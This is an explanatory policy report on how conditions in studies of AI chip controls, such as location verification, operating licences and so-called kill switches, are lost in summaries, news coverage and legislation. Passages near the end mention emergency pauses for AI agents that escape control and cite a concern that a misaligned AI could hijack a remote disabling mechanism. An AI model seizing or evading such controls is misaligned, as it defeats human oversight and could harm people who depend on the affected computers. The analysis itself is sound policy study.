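# How Technical Caveats Are Lost When AI Governance Research Is Condensed for Policymakers

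## What is a technical caveat, and how does a study reach policymakers?

Research on AI governance studies how governments and companies could control the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns technical mechanisms, such as features in computer chips that would let an outside party check where a chip is or what its owner does with it. Researchers usually conclude that such a mechanism would work only under certain conditions, for example if engineers first strengthen the hardware, or if the people trying to defeat it have limited resources. Few legislators read the studies themselves. They get summaries, one-page handouts, short briefings and news stories, which leave out some of these conditions. The American debate over AI chips is a useful example because researchers, advocates, industry groups and members of Congress have all written about the same few mechanisms.

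One example is location verification, which means checking where a chip is in a way that its holder cannot easily falsify. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a reliable way of locating chips would help catch smugglers who get around the restrictions. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), has as its main finding that a software-only version seems feasible and relatively cheap to put on chips in the near future. A few pages later, it adds that technically advanced adversaries could still manipulate the system and that several questions must be answered before such a solution is viable. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, called location verification "a proven technology that can deploy at scale" when it endorsed the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress against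 chip smuggling.

The Fund may have had evidence other than the IAPS paper in mind. Even so, a legislator who read only the endorsement would not learn that the answer depends on who is trying to cheat. Opponents of the bill also leave out detail. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which the chip designer Nvidia belongs, described the bill's tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That description omits that researchers had judged a software version feasible and cheap.

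A technical caveat is a condition, limit or uncertainty without which a technical finding does not hold as stated. A reader can test for one by deleting the words and checking whether the finding is still true. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that robust protection against tampering will be essential, possibly even against attackers with a state's resources. This is a technical caveat, because deleting it would make the mechanisms seem much closer to usable than they are. They also note that one author's views are not those of RAND, the research organisation where that author holds a fellowship, but deleting this would not change any finding about chips.

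A conditional finding is a result that holds only under stated conditions. Condensation is the rewriting of a study as a shorter document for readers who will not read the study. A researcher who doubts an abstract can check the relevant page of the study, but a legislative aide reading a handout usually doesn't have the study at hand or the time to check it.

### Locating a chip and disabling a chip

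An on-chip mechanism is a security feature in a chip or its firmware that lets someone verify or restrict the chip's use. Firmware is the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions, and the manufacturer can update it after sale. A security module is a dedicated component that guards secret keys and checks the rest of the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, outlines a design in which such a module would confirm that the firmware is valid and up to date, and would block the chip from operating if it is not. Parts of this are already in common use. Apple uses on-chip features to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to check remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised.

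That second use is an example of remote attestation, in which a chip proves its state to an outside party. The chip signs a statement, for instance about the software it is running, with its own private key, and the outside party checks the signature. IAPS compares this to mobile phone registration. A phone sends its identification number to the network when it registers, and the network blocks the phone if the number is on a list of stolen phones.

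Location verification is one kind of remote attestation. In its delay-based form, or ping-based form, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed answer, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance D in kilometres is

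D = 200 × T

so a chip whose signal takes 5 milliseconds to arrive can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places narrow the region down, often to something nearer the size of a country than of a city. At the end of the procedure the regulator knows more than before, and the chip runs exactly as it did.

An operating licence is a digital key that has to be renewed periodically. Without a valid key, the chip stops working or works at reduced capacity. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, each key expires after a set amount of computation, and the owner must then get another from a regulator. The regulator can therefore disable or slow the chip by refusing the next key, without sending the chip a command.

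Locating a chip and disabling it are separate capabilities, though a government could combine them. Location reports might only inform regulators, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, or might trigger a lock that stops chips from working in prohibited countries. IAPS mentions such "region locking" as one possible response to a suspicious location but does not cover its design. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, also separated the two when he described a planned bill in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). One aim was to track chips, and the other was to keep unlicensed chips from booting up, which would be harder to build. Politicians and reporters have since used "kill switch" for several different mechanisms, and the distinction is often lost. This matters when weighing evidence, because a trial in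 which software locates chips cheaply is no evidence about the cost of a tamper-proof licence, and the dangers of remote disabling do not necessarily apply to a location check.

### Six kinds of caveat

The caveats in studies of these mechanisms fall into roughly six kinds.

- Threat model (who is likely to attack the mechanism, with what access and resources): CNAS warns that companies do not typically design the commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand.
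- Readiness (how far the mechanism has come from idea through prototype to tested deployment): in May 2025 Reuters reported that the technology for verifying a chip's location existed but had not come into broad use.
- Scope (which problem the mechanism solves): IAPS separates showing that a chip is outside restricted countries from finding a chip anywhere in the world, and recommends prompt adoption only for the first.
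- Dependency (what else must exist): the mechanisms in the CNAS report need a system for tracking who owns the chips and, in some settings, physical inspections.
- Range of an estimate: IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods anywhere from about 10 to about 1,000 kilometres.
- Time or cost: CNAS estimates that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in as little as 18 months and as much as four years.

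The kinds overlap (the last example is also a range), and some caveats depend on others. What counts as "adequate" security in the 18-month estimate, for example, depends on the attacker. CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial one, they spend heavily and do not care who finds out. For some settings it may be enough to make chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a permanent trace, provided that inspectors can occasionally visit. Without inspectors, the chip itself has to resist the attack, which is harder to engineer. So a summary that leaves out the threat model also makes the time estimate hard to interpret, even if it copies the numbers correctly.

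### The documents between a study and a law

A finding usually passes through the following documents, more or less in this order.

| Document | Who writes it | Usual length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Researchers | Tens of pages | Sets out methods, evidence and open problems |
| Executive summary | The same researchers, often with an editor | One page to several | Gives a busy reader the main finding and the recommendations |
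| Press release | Communications staff | About one page | Attracts journalists and interview requests |
| One-pager | Advocacy groups, companies, trade associations, sometimes researchers | One or two pages | Supports or opposes a measure, and stays with the legislator's staff after a meeting |
| Oral briefing or testimony | An expert, advocate or company representative | Minutes | Makes a case in person and opens the way to questions |
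| News story | Journalists | A few hundred words to a few thousand | Informs the public, officials included |
| Bill text | Legislators' staff and legislative lawyers | A few pages to hundreds | Creates legal duties |

The order is only typical. Foster's plan was in the news before he had introduced a bill, for instance.

The *Secure, Governable Chips* report shows the first few steps. CNAS (2024) announced it the same day in a press release with six recommendations. The last is for chip firms to "build and harden" security features, which preserves the need for hardening in some form, but the release omits the estimate of 18 months to four years and the three adversarial settings. About two weeks later, *Wired* published *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), which explained that a regulator could cut off access to AI training by refusing to renew a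 licence, and added that Nvidia's training chips already come with secure cryptographic modules. This is accurate and encouraging, but the passages that CNAS reposted on its website omit the other half of the finding, that the existing features need hardening before anyone relies on them against determined attackers.

One-pagers have their own manuals. ISTE's *How to Create a One-Pager for Policymakers*, a guide from an education-technology association, explains that the format exists because policymakers seldom have time to read all the literature on a question. According to Futures Without Violence's *How to Write a One-pager*, the usual contents are background, key facts, a recommended action and its benefits. That list has no place for the conditions under which the action would fail, although the guide does tell writers to be honest about the effect where results will not be immediate.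 COMPASS's *How to Craft a Great One-Pager* similarly tells scientists to start with the point and leave background and context for later. This is sound advice for getting a page read, but the caveats of a technical study tend to be in the material that the writer has moved down the page or cut.

Hearings condense research further. Many Senate committees limit witnesses' speaking time, so witnesses typically present only a shortened version of their written testimony, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). A committee may then have its staff summarise the oral testimony, which shortens it again. Members still have the full written statement and can ask about what the witness left out. In the House, each committee member who wants to question a witness gets five minutes, according to the service's *House Committee Hearings*. Private briefings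 may leave no written record. Foster said Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could of course implement the bill's measures, but they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this, Newsroom America reported.

Although the bill comes last, it is one of the most detailed documents in this case. Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is the version of the Chip Security Act offered to the House. It runs to 24 pages and restores many of the caveats as legal clauses. The Secretary of Commerce would require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. Exporters could comply through on-site audits, attestations by trusted companies, ping-based checks or other mechanisms that the Secretary accepts. Later assessments would have to cover how easily someone could tamper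 with each method and what it would cost to defeat it at scale, so the government would have to study the threat model. A further clause provides that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, though it does not forbid one.

Officials and politicians then condense the Chip Security Act itself. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), which estimates what legislation will cost, described the mechanisms as "potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers," which kept the alternatives in a single clause. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, left the alternatives out when she said in public that any exported chip should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to." Eastland quoted her in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* in December 2026, when congressional leaders had agreed to attach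 the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

### Omitted, weakened or contradicted

A summary can omit a caveat entirely. The IAPS paper has a one-page executive summary and a longer detailed summary. Both describe the paper, in the same words, as an initial introduction that briefly discusses obstacles and requirements. In the detailed summary, the next sentence is the caveat that open questions remain before such a solution is viable. The executive summary omits this caveat and moves on to the main finding.

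Omitting material is not a fault in itself, since a one-page summary of a paper of at least 36 pages must leave out nearly everything. Readers of the summary lose little by not knowing that researchers once faked a satellite-navigation signal for about $200, because the paper recommends a different method. An omission becomes a problem when it makes a remaining sentence untrue, or when the missing information would have changed the reader's decision.

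Weakening is harder to spot, because the caveat is still on the page. In the CNAS report, the technology must be hardened before anyone can rely on it for export controls. In the press release, hardening is only a step that leading firms should take early. Both statements are in the full report, but CNAS carried over only the recommendation, so a reader could reasonably think that hardening would improve a technology that already works.

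In the last case, the short text contradicts the caveat. "Proven technology" seems to contradict open questions about viability. "Untested" seems to err in the other direction, because Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of AI chips across its data centres. The dates need checking before anyone calls this a contradiction, because the IAPS paper is older than the bill and the technology's readiness changes. In the same week that Warren spoke, for example, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to adopt software that can track its processors, according to Eastland. A summary also needs to specify what the technology is proven or untested for. Google has no motive to deceive itself about where its own chips are, so its experience is evidence against "untested" but weak evidence of how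 well the same check would work against a smuggler.

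## How did proposals for controls on AI chips come to be called "kill switches"?

In early 2024, three groups of researchers published proposals for controlling AI chips. Some of the mechanisms would let a regulator disable a chip, while others would only limit a chip or report on its use. By the end of March, journalists and a critic at a think tank had between them applied the phrase "kill switch" to the work of all three groups. The phrase fairly describes some of the mechanisms, but most of the people who used it left out the conditions under which the researchers would consider disabling a chip. Some said the purpose was to stop an AI system that has gone wrong, when it was to stop a smuggler.

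### What the researchers proposed

CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips* on 8 January 2024. In the executive summary, CNAS claims that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features that on-chip controls would need. A few paragraphs later, it warns that these features need hardening. It estimates that this work alone would take 18 months to four years, so manufacturing the new chips and getting them into data centres would presumably take longer still.

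CNAS also proposes introducing the controls in stages, so it is hard to call them simply ready or not ready. A firmware update could soon put an early form of operating licence on chips going to places where smuggling is likely. Tamper-evident chips would follow, and then tamper-resistant ones. CNAS offers the firmware update only as an extra precaution for exports that companies have already planned. It wants substantial testing before anyone relies on the mechanisms in harder settings, such as exports of controlled chips to China, and suggests starting with a public prize for finding weaknesses in today's chips.

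The licensing scheme's main near-term purpose is to enforce export controls by refusing new keys to a company that acquired its chips in breach of an export agreement. CNAS compares the licence to the product keys that unlock proprietary software, and says the scheme requires neither secret monitoring nor a "back door" (a hidden way into a system).

The press release omits the time estimate and also the operating licence, the feature critics would object to most. In it, CNAS mentions "security features" that would protect national security and user privacy, but a journalist who read only the release would not learn that the proposal involved stopping chips.

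*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 14 February 2024) covers a much wider field. It discusses how governments could use their control over computing hardware to see what AI developers are doing, direct resources and enforce rules. One idea for enforcement is a licence much like CNAS's, in the form of a signed digital certificate on a small extra processor. Another is to divide a metaphorical "start switch" among several parties, so that a risky training run (the computation that produces an AI model) could begin only if all of them approved. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open.

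The paper describes technical enforcement as "highly speculative" and its feasibility as unproven, and it acknowledges leaving out many of the engineering details. It says remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and even then only in a limited set of cases. Criminals, or an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend, might take over the disabling mechanism and shut down computers that other people depend on, causing large financial losses or even endangering lives. Governments could also abuse remote enforcement. The paper's authors do not agree on which of the mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. The phrase "kill switches" appears in the chapter on risks, as an example of remote enforcement that can make systems less secure.

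### The coverage of February 2024

The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a news page published with the paper, did not use the phrase "kill switch". It mentioned the "start switch" and a technology for disabling chips remotely "in extreme circumstances", and reported that the authors considered their suggestions "exploratory". The next day, Health Tech World's *Aim AI policies at hardware to ensure safety, experts say* (2024) repeated the "start switch" passage almost word for word. Dark Reading's *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like* (2024), written for the computer security industry, also did not use "kill switch". It used the word "exploratory" in its first sentence and quoted the authors' condition about extremely high harm.

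Other outlets wrote "kill switch", several of them in the headline. The Register, a technology news site, reported that researchers had suggested building kill switches into the chips, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Scientists Propose AI Apocalypse Kill Switches*. PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* credits The Register and says the aim is to prevent "that whole Skynet thing", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* and Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* also used the phrase.

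| Account | Name for the mechanism | Doubts about feasibility | Only for extreme harm | Risk of hijacking or abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Cambridge | "Start switch", "remote disabling" | "Exploratory" | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Dark Reading | "Remotely disable" | "Exploratory" | Yes, in a quotation | "Significant downsides", unspecified |
| Slashdot, quoting The Register | "Kill switches" | None | No | Criminals could exploit it |
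| HotHardware | "Kill switch" | Not every idea is feasible | No | Hackers or repressive governments could use it |
| Tom's Hardware | "Kill switches" | Outsiders may be unable to reach the hardware | No | Criminals could disable legitimate users |

Cambridge and Dark Reading, which avoided "kill switch", kept the condition about extreme harm but said little or nothing about hijacking. The three accounts that used the phrase covered hijacking but left out the condition. The phrase itself may explain this, since anyone who hears of a kill switch is likely to wonder who else could press it. But five accounts are too few to rule out chance, and Slashdot marked a cut in its extract from The Register, so the full article may have included more than the extract shows. Leaving out the condition matters more than leaving out a detail about certificates would, because without it a last resort looks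 like a routine regulatory tool.

HotHardware also changed the target of the controls from the chips' owners to the AI itself. Sastry and colleagues describe a regulator checking whether chips are operating legitimately and disabling them if they break the rules. In HotHardware's version, the regulator verifies the legitimacy of an AI and shuts it down "if it begins misbehaving". The paper does discuss catastrophic risks from AI, so HotHardware did not invent the connection, but stopping an owner who breaks the rules is a different problem from stopping an AI that does. Slashdot's readers argued over this. One pointed out that cutting the power would stop any computer. Another answered that the chips would be in other countries' data centres, where the United States does not control the power, and that the mechanism should be called DRM, the technology that stops buyers from using films or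 software without a valid licence. That term is close to CNAS's own comparison with product keys, and more accurate than Slashdot's headline.

Tom's Hardware made a different mistake by presenting several of the paper's risks of governing AI through hardware as "potential risks of AI". Some entries are still right, such as the one on reports from cloud companies exposing private information. But Sastry and colleagues were worried that restrictions on computing would slow economic growth, while the article's entry on economic harm described AI destabilising labour markets, which turned a reason for caution about regulation into a reason to regulate.

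### An opponent's version

In March 2024, Daniel Castro attacked the CNAS report and a RAND report in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He describes two mechanisms from the RAND report. One is offline licensing, in which each key covers a set amount of computation. The other, a "fixed set", allows chips to communicate only within a pre-authorised group or only below a maximum rate, so that nobody can combine chips from small devices into a supercomputer. Castro reports that RAND meant both mechanisms to complement export controls, not replace them.

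Castro explains licensing clearly and fairly. If Nvidia sold 10,000 chips to an Indian company that resold them to a Chinese firm, Nvidia or the American government could refuse further licences, and the chips would become useless. Most people would call that a kill switch. But he also applies the label to the fixed set, which leaves every chip running and which he calls much narrower and far less controversial.

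He quotes CNAS's opening question about whether updates to export rules could arrive "through a simple software update, backed by secure hardware", but omits the time estimate and CNAS's later warning that the hardware is not yet secure enough. Bias is too simple an explanation, because years of extra engineering would have supported his complaint that the measures would burden American chipmakers. His main objection, though, depends on the mechanism working. If it does, foreign customers have to worry that the American government could shut down their computing clusters, just as American officials worry about Chinese control of connected cars and port cranes.

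The omission from Castro's article that most affects the argument is CNAS's case about competitiveness. Castro argues that on-chip controls would add nothing for customers and would make American chips harder to sell. CNAS argues that broad export controls already harm American firms, and that on-chip controls would allow narrower restrictions and so more exports. They are comparing on-chip controls with different alternatives. Castro has the stronger case if Washington would otherwise allow the sale, and he thinks the export controls are a dubious policy anyway. But if Washington would otherwise ban the sale, selling a chip with a licence may be better for Nvidia than not selling one.

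### China's summons and Nvidia's reply

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with American export restrictions. The Trump administration had blocked the chip's sale to China in April and lifted the block in July, about two weeks before the summons. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reported that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts for the claim that Nvidia had developed mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulator also referred to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features.

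English versions of the claim differ in whether they suggest that the technologies are already in Nvidia's chips. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) says the technologies "are already mature", and China Daily (2025) likewise wrote that they "have matured". A company can have a mature technology without putting it in a particular product. But Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) used a translation in which the experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have" mature tracking and shutdown technologies, which suggests that every chip sold includes a shutdown mechanism.

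None of these reports identifies the experts, so it is impossible to say which study, if any, the regulator had in mind. CNAS's finding was more modest than the regulator's claim. According to its executive summary, current AI chips have some but not all components of the proposed design. CNAS (2024) also reposted a *Wired* passage about a demonstration in November 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, and the security company Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. A demonstration on an Intel processor is weak evidence for a mature way of shutting down an Nvidia chip. If the regulator was relying on work like this, it left out the need for hardening, but it may equally have had other evidence or none.

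The claim puzzled some technical readers. One commenter on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) asked how a chip could be shut down remotely when it sits inside a computer and cannot receive commands from outside. Another comment on the page pointed out that in a Chinese data centre that blocks remote connections, the technology would either do nothing or disable the chip entirely. An operating licence needs no incoming command and is designed to disable the chip in that situation, so blocking the connection would not keep the chip running. The owner would have to defeat the security module itself, so whether the mechanism works depends on how well that module is hardened.

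Nvidia denied the accusation the same day. In early August, it published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, and Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reports that Nvidia also issued the denial in Chinese. In the reply, Reber was both reassuring Chinese buyers and arguing against American politicians who wanted new controls.

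He first defined his target as controls that can remotely disable chips "without user knowledge and consent". CNAS's licence fits this poorly, because the buyer would know about it and have to keep renewing it. He later widened the target to anything hardwired and beyond the user's control, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. That does describe an operating licence. A reader could easily take the very strong case against secret switches as a case against open ones, which is harder to make.

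Reber's denial is compatible with CNAS's claim that many of the features are already on the chips, because a component that checks whether firmware is genuine does not by itself let anyone turn the chip off. Reber agrees with Sastry and colleagues that hackers could exploit a disabling mechanism, but they leave room for one in extreme cases, while he wrote that such controls are "always a bad idea". His main historical example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 National Security Agency encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. CNAS (2024) had already acknowledged in December that chip mechanisms include undesirable designs, and had contrasted Apple's security module with an example from the National Security Agency. Clipper is good evidence against a back door into private messages, but weaker evidence against a licence that gives nobody access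 to the user's data.

On 10 August, despite the denials, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV called the H20 neither advanced nor safe, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025). But China had other reasons for suspicion. Geopolitechs notes that China's Ministry of State Security had warned about back doors in foreign chips on 21 July, ten days before the summons. American officials had also publicly described the H20 as not advanced. Beijing may have used the experts' supposed finding to justify a position it already held.

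### The clause in the Chip Security Act

Members of Congress have since used the label in the kill-switch clause of the Chip Security Act's 2026 version. When Foster and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025, Tang described it as requiring "security mechanisms" to detect smuggling or exploitation. That phrase could cover a way to disable chips, but the clause makes clear that the section does not oblige the Secretary of Commerce to include one.

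The 2026 text would not by itself stop the government from seeking a kill switch under another law. A supporter who told legislators that it bans kill switches would therefore be wrong, as would an opponent who said it mandates them.

### From smuggled chips to rogue AI

By September 2026, the CNAS proposal was being presented as serving a new purpose, stopping AI systems that escape human control. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes OpenAI's emergency procedure, in which staff pause an AI agent's activity unless they identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes, and a Salesforce product named "Agent Kill Switch", which blocks the credentials that an agent needs. Under the heading "The proposed ultimate kill switch", it then describes the CNAS operating licence, which would cut off an AI system's computing resources.

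Axios kept the most important caveat by reporting that versions of the technology exist but that CNAS thinks they need hardening. CNAS's own press release made this less clear. Axios left out the time estimate and the technology's original purpose, which was to enforce export controls. It also made a reason for optimism about international cooperation look like an obstacle. CNAS had written that only a small number of countries would need to coordinate, because a few allies control the supply chain for advanced chips. Axios dropped "only a small number" and wrote that countries with access to the chips would need to coordinate.

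The hardening caveat keeps its wording but is less relevant to the new purpose. CNAS had in mind an attacker with physical access to the chip, and its estimate is mostly about making chips show or resist physical tampering. A rogue AI would presumably attack through software, and the chip's owner might well be trying to stop it too. The estimate is therefore little guide to how long it would take to build a defence against such an attack. Sastry and colleagues also list a misaligned AI among the possible hijackers of a remote disabling mechanism, so in their analysis the system that the "ultimate kill switch" was supposed to stop could use it as a weapon.

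### Where the label fits

It is fair to call a strict operating licence a kill switch, because it stops an unlicensed chip altogether. But the phrase suggests a button with an immediate effect, whereas a licence stops a chip only when the current key expires, and a mild version would only slow the chip down. The phrase also suggests that one government would hold the button. Castro feared this, reasonably under the arrangement he describes, but other arrangements are possible. O'Gara and colleagues expect licensing to give countries more confidence that others are complying with shared rules. Sastry and colleagues consider dividing control among several parties, though they warn that this would give each party a powerful veto.

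The label "kill switch" is wrong for a fixed set, which limits only the connections between chips. It is less clear whether the label fits verification of what a chip is computing. Verification by itself only produces information, but under the CNAS proposal a regulator could use the operating licence against an owner who refused a legally required check. Castro was right that verification and the licence would work together. A short document could report this accurately by saying that the licence is the part that stops the chip.

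Location verification fits the label worst, because the chip keeps running whatever the check finds. One source of the confusion is Foster's 2025 plan, which paired tracking with a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* presented Reber's post as a direct response to a proposal of that kind. But the passage Geopolitechs quotes from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended only that officials explore location verification, and did not mention disabling anything. About a week after the plan's release, the Chinese regulator asked Nvidia about tracking and remote shutdown together.

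## How did location verification go from a conditional finding to "proven technology"?

A location check cannot stop a chip, so the argument over it has mostly been about whether it works. In 2024, IAPS concluded that software could probably show that a chip was outside China at low cost, but that a well-equipped owner might still fool it. Supporters of the Chip Security Act later called the technology "proven", while the chip industry's trade group called it "untested". The disagreement has since narrowed, mainly because Nvidia built a version of the technology itself. It is still unclear how well the check would work against a determined smuggler.

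### What IAPS found

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends prompt adoption only for checks that a chip is not in a restricted country. Locating chips anywhere in the world would let a regulator do more, such as spot a large cluster used to train AI, but the regulator would need to know the chips' locations to within a few kilometres.

Ruling out a country is easier than finding a chip. An owner can easily delay the chip's response, but this only raises its greatest possible distance, and a chip that might be in China fails the check. Delay is much more useful to a cheat when the aim is to find the chip, because it can blur the estimate or shift it to the wrong place. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which delays alone moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection.

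IAPS gives an example using real network measurements and a server in Osaka. A signal from a chip in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach the server, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka (4.665 ms × 200 km/ms), which is too near to be in China. If the Japanese buyer had resold the chip to a restricted company in Shanghai, the signal would take 24.24 milliseconds and the limit would be 4,848 km, a range that includes most of China and many other places. Regulators would then know only that they could not rule out China and should investigate.

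A chip that is where its owner says it is can also fail verification, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. In one example from the paper, a packet travels about 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, although the cities are only 7,500 km apart. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. With a delay that long, the chip could be anywhere on Earth.

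To pass the check from inside China, a smuggler would have to make the chip's answer arrive sooner than it would over fibre. The check assumes that signals travel at fibre speed, 200 km per millisecond, so a faster link would make the chip seem nearer than it is. IAPS thinks this would take a great deal of effort and might not be practical. It suggests calculating instead with the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. But the limit for the chip in Tokyo would then grow from 933 km to about 1,400 km, far enough to reach China, and a legal chip would fail the check. After some experimenting with real measurements, IAPS estimates that this would happen often, perhaps in more than half of cases.

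IAPS is also concerned about private cables, which carry signals faster than the public internet does. They are mainly a problem when a regulator estimates a chip's position from typical internet speeds. A strict limit based on the speed of light in fibre is less affected, because no ordinary fibre cable can exceed that speed.

Attackers could also defeat the check without manipulating timing. They could take over one of the servers, or extract the secret key with which the chip signs its answers and use it to answer from another computer. IAPS assumes that the chip can keep its key secret and refers readers to the CNAS report for research on whether it can. Even if the check itself is pure software, it depends on the same security modules that CNAS wanted to harden.

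The security that location verification needs depends on who owns the chip. IAPS uses CNAS's three adversarial settings and thinks basic security would be enough for chips owned by an American technology company that fears being caught. Chips owned by a shell company that spends heavily and conceals its activities would need "exceptionally secure" software or hardware, and those owned by a hostile state would need protection that engineers can prove secure. IAPS doubts that even the best delay-based methods could reliably locate every chip held by such shell companies or hostile states.

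IAPS recommends the technology anyway, comparing it to a spam filter, which stops most junk mail but not the cleverest senders. A central registry of chips would help, because smugglers would then need to obtain chips registered close to where they wanted to run them. IAPS thinks this would make large-scale cheating impractical for almost anyone except a state. Smuggling researcher Erich Grunewald, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says illicit shipments range from a handful of processors to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. A weak check might therefore miss the smallest shipments but still make the largest very hard to hide.

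The paper ends with questions that need answers before such a system could work. They include whether manufacturers or a government agency would run the checks, who would prevent their misuse, and whether American or foreign laws stand in the way. Engineers would also have to settle the cryptographic design, including where each chip stores its keys, and decide how many servers to install and where.

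### What survived in IAPS's own summaries

The executive summary gives the main finding as "feasible and relatively cheap", and adds that a system would probably cost less than $1,000,000 to set up and run for several years. But IAPS advises chip companies only to experiment with the technology, on chips that smugglers are particularly likely to want, and admits that the method is much less precise than satellite navigation (GPS).

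On cheating, however, the executive summary says only that delay-based checks would be harder to falsify than GPS. That is true, but the paper itself describes GPS as trivially easy to fake. The warning about capable adversaries first appears in the detailed summary. A legislator who read only the first page would not learn how well the checks resist cheating, only that they do so better than GPS.

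IAPS condensed the paper again for its website. The web page repeats most of the executive summary word for word. It keeps the cost estimate but leaves out the paragraph about GPS, which contained the comparison and the admission about precision.

That estimate has a weaker basis than its position suggests. In a footnote, IAPS describes its server costs as "extremely tentative": $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server, and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. It expects the world to need several dozen servers at most. For 36 servers over three years, the total is

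36 × ($1,500 + 3 × $2,000) = $270,000

at the lower end and

36 × ($3,000 + 3 × $6,500) = $810,000

at the upper end. With 60 servers over five years, the upper figure rises to $2.13 million. A government would also have to pay for a registry and for investigators to follow up on failed checks, and chip companies would have to write and maintain the software.

Even so, this is probably the least harmful omission. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026, American authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending more than $300 million worth of AI servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. Whether the checking servers cost $1 million or $5 million matters little compared with a single case of that size.

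### How near is "within 50 miles"?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page that answers the bill's critics, puts the accuracy of ping-based checks at "within ~50 miles", or about 80 km. This figure is much more exact than the IAPS range of roughly 10 to 1,000 km and near its optimistic end, and the page attaches no conditions to it.

The conditions follow from the speed of light. IAPS's formula uses the one-way travel time, but a server normally times the whole exchange, there and back. If R is the round-trip time in milliseconds, the signal has covered the distance twice, and the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

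D = 100 × R

A round trip of 1 millisecond means the chip is at most 100 km from the server, and a round trip of 10 milliseconds means it is at most 1,000 km away. A single server can show that a chip is within 80 km only if the round trip takes no more than 0.8 milliseconds.

That leaves very little time for anything except travel. The chip has to sign its answer, and the signing time counts towards the total unless the server can safely subtract it. If signing took half a millisecond, the signal would have only 0.3 milliseconds left to travel, and the chip would have to be within 30 km of the server even if the cable ran straight. The server in Osaka could never locate a chip in Tokyo to within 50 miles, because the cities are about 400 km apart and light in fibre takes about 4 milliseconds to make the round trip.

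Several servers can locate a chip more precisely than one. Each server's round-trip time sets the radius of a circle around it, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. If two servers are 300 km apart and each has a round trip of 2 milliseconds to the same chip, either measurement alone would place the chip only within 200 km of that server. Together they confine it to a lens-shaped area about 100 km across and 265 km long, which a third server in the right place could shorten. If all the servers are on one side of the chip, though, the far side of the area is less tightly bounded. IAPS observes that in the studies it surveyed, the estimated position tended to fall near an edge of the server network.

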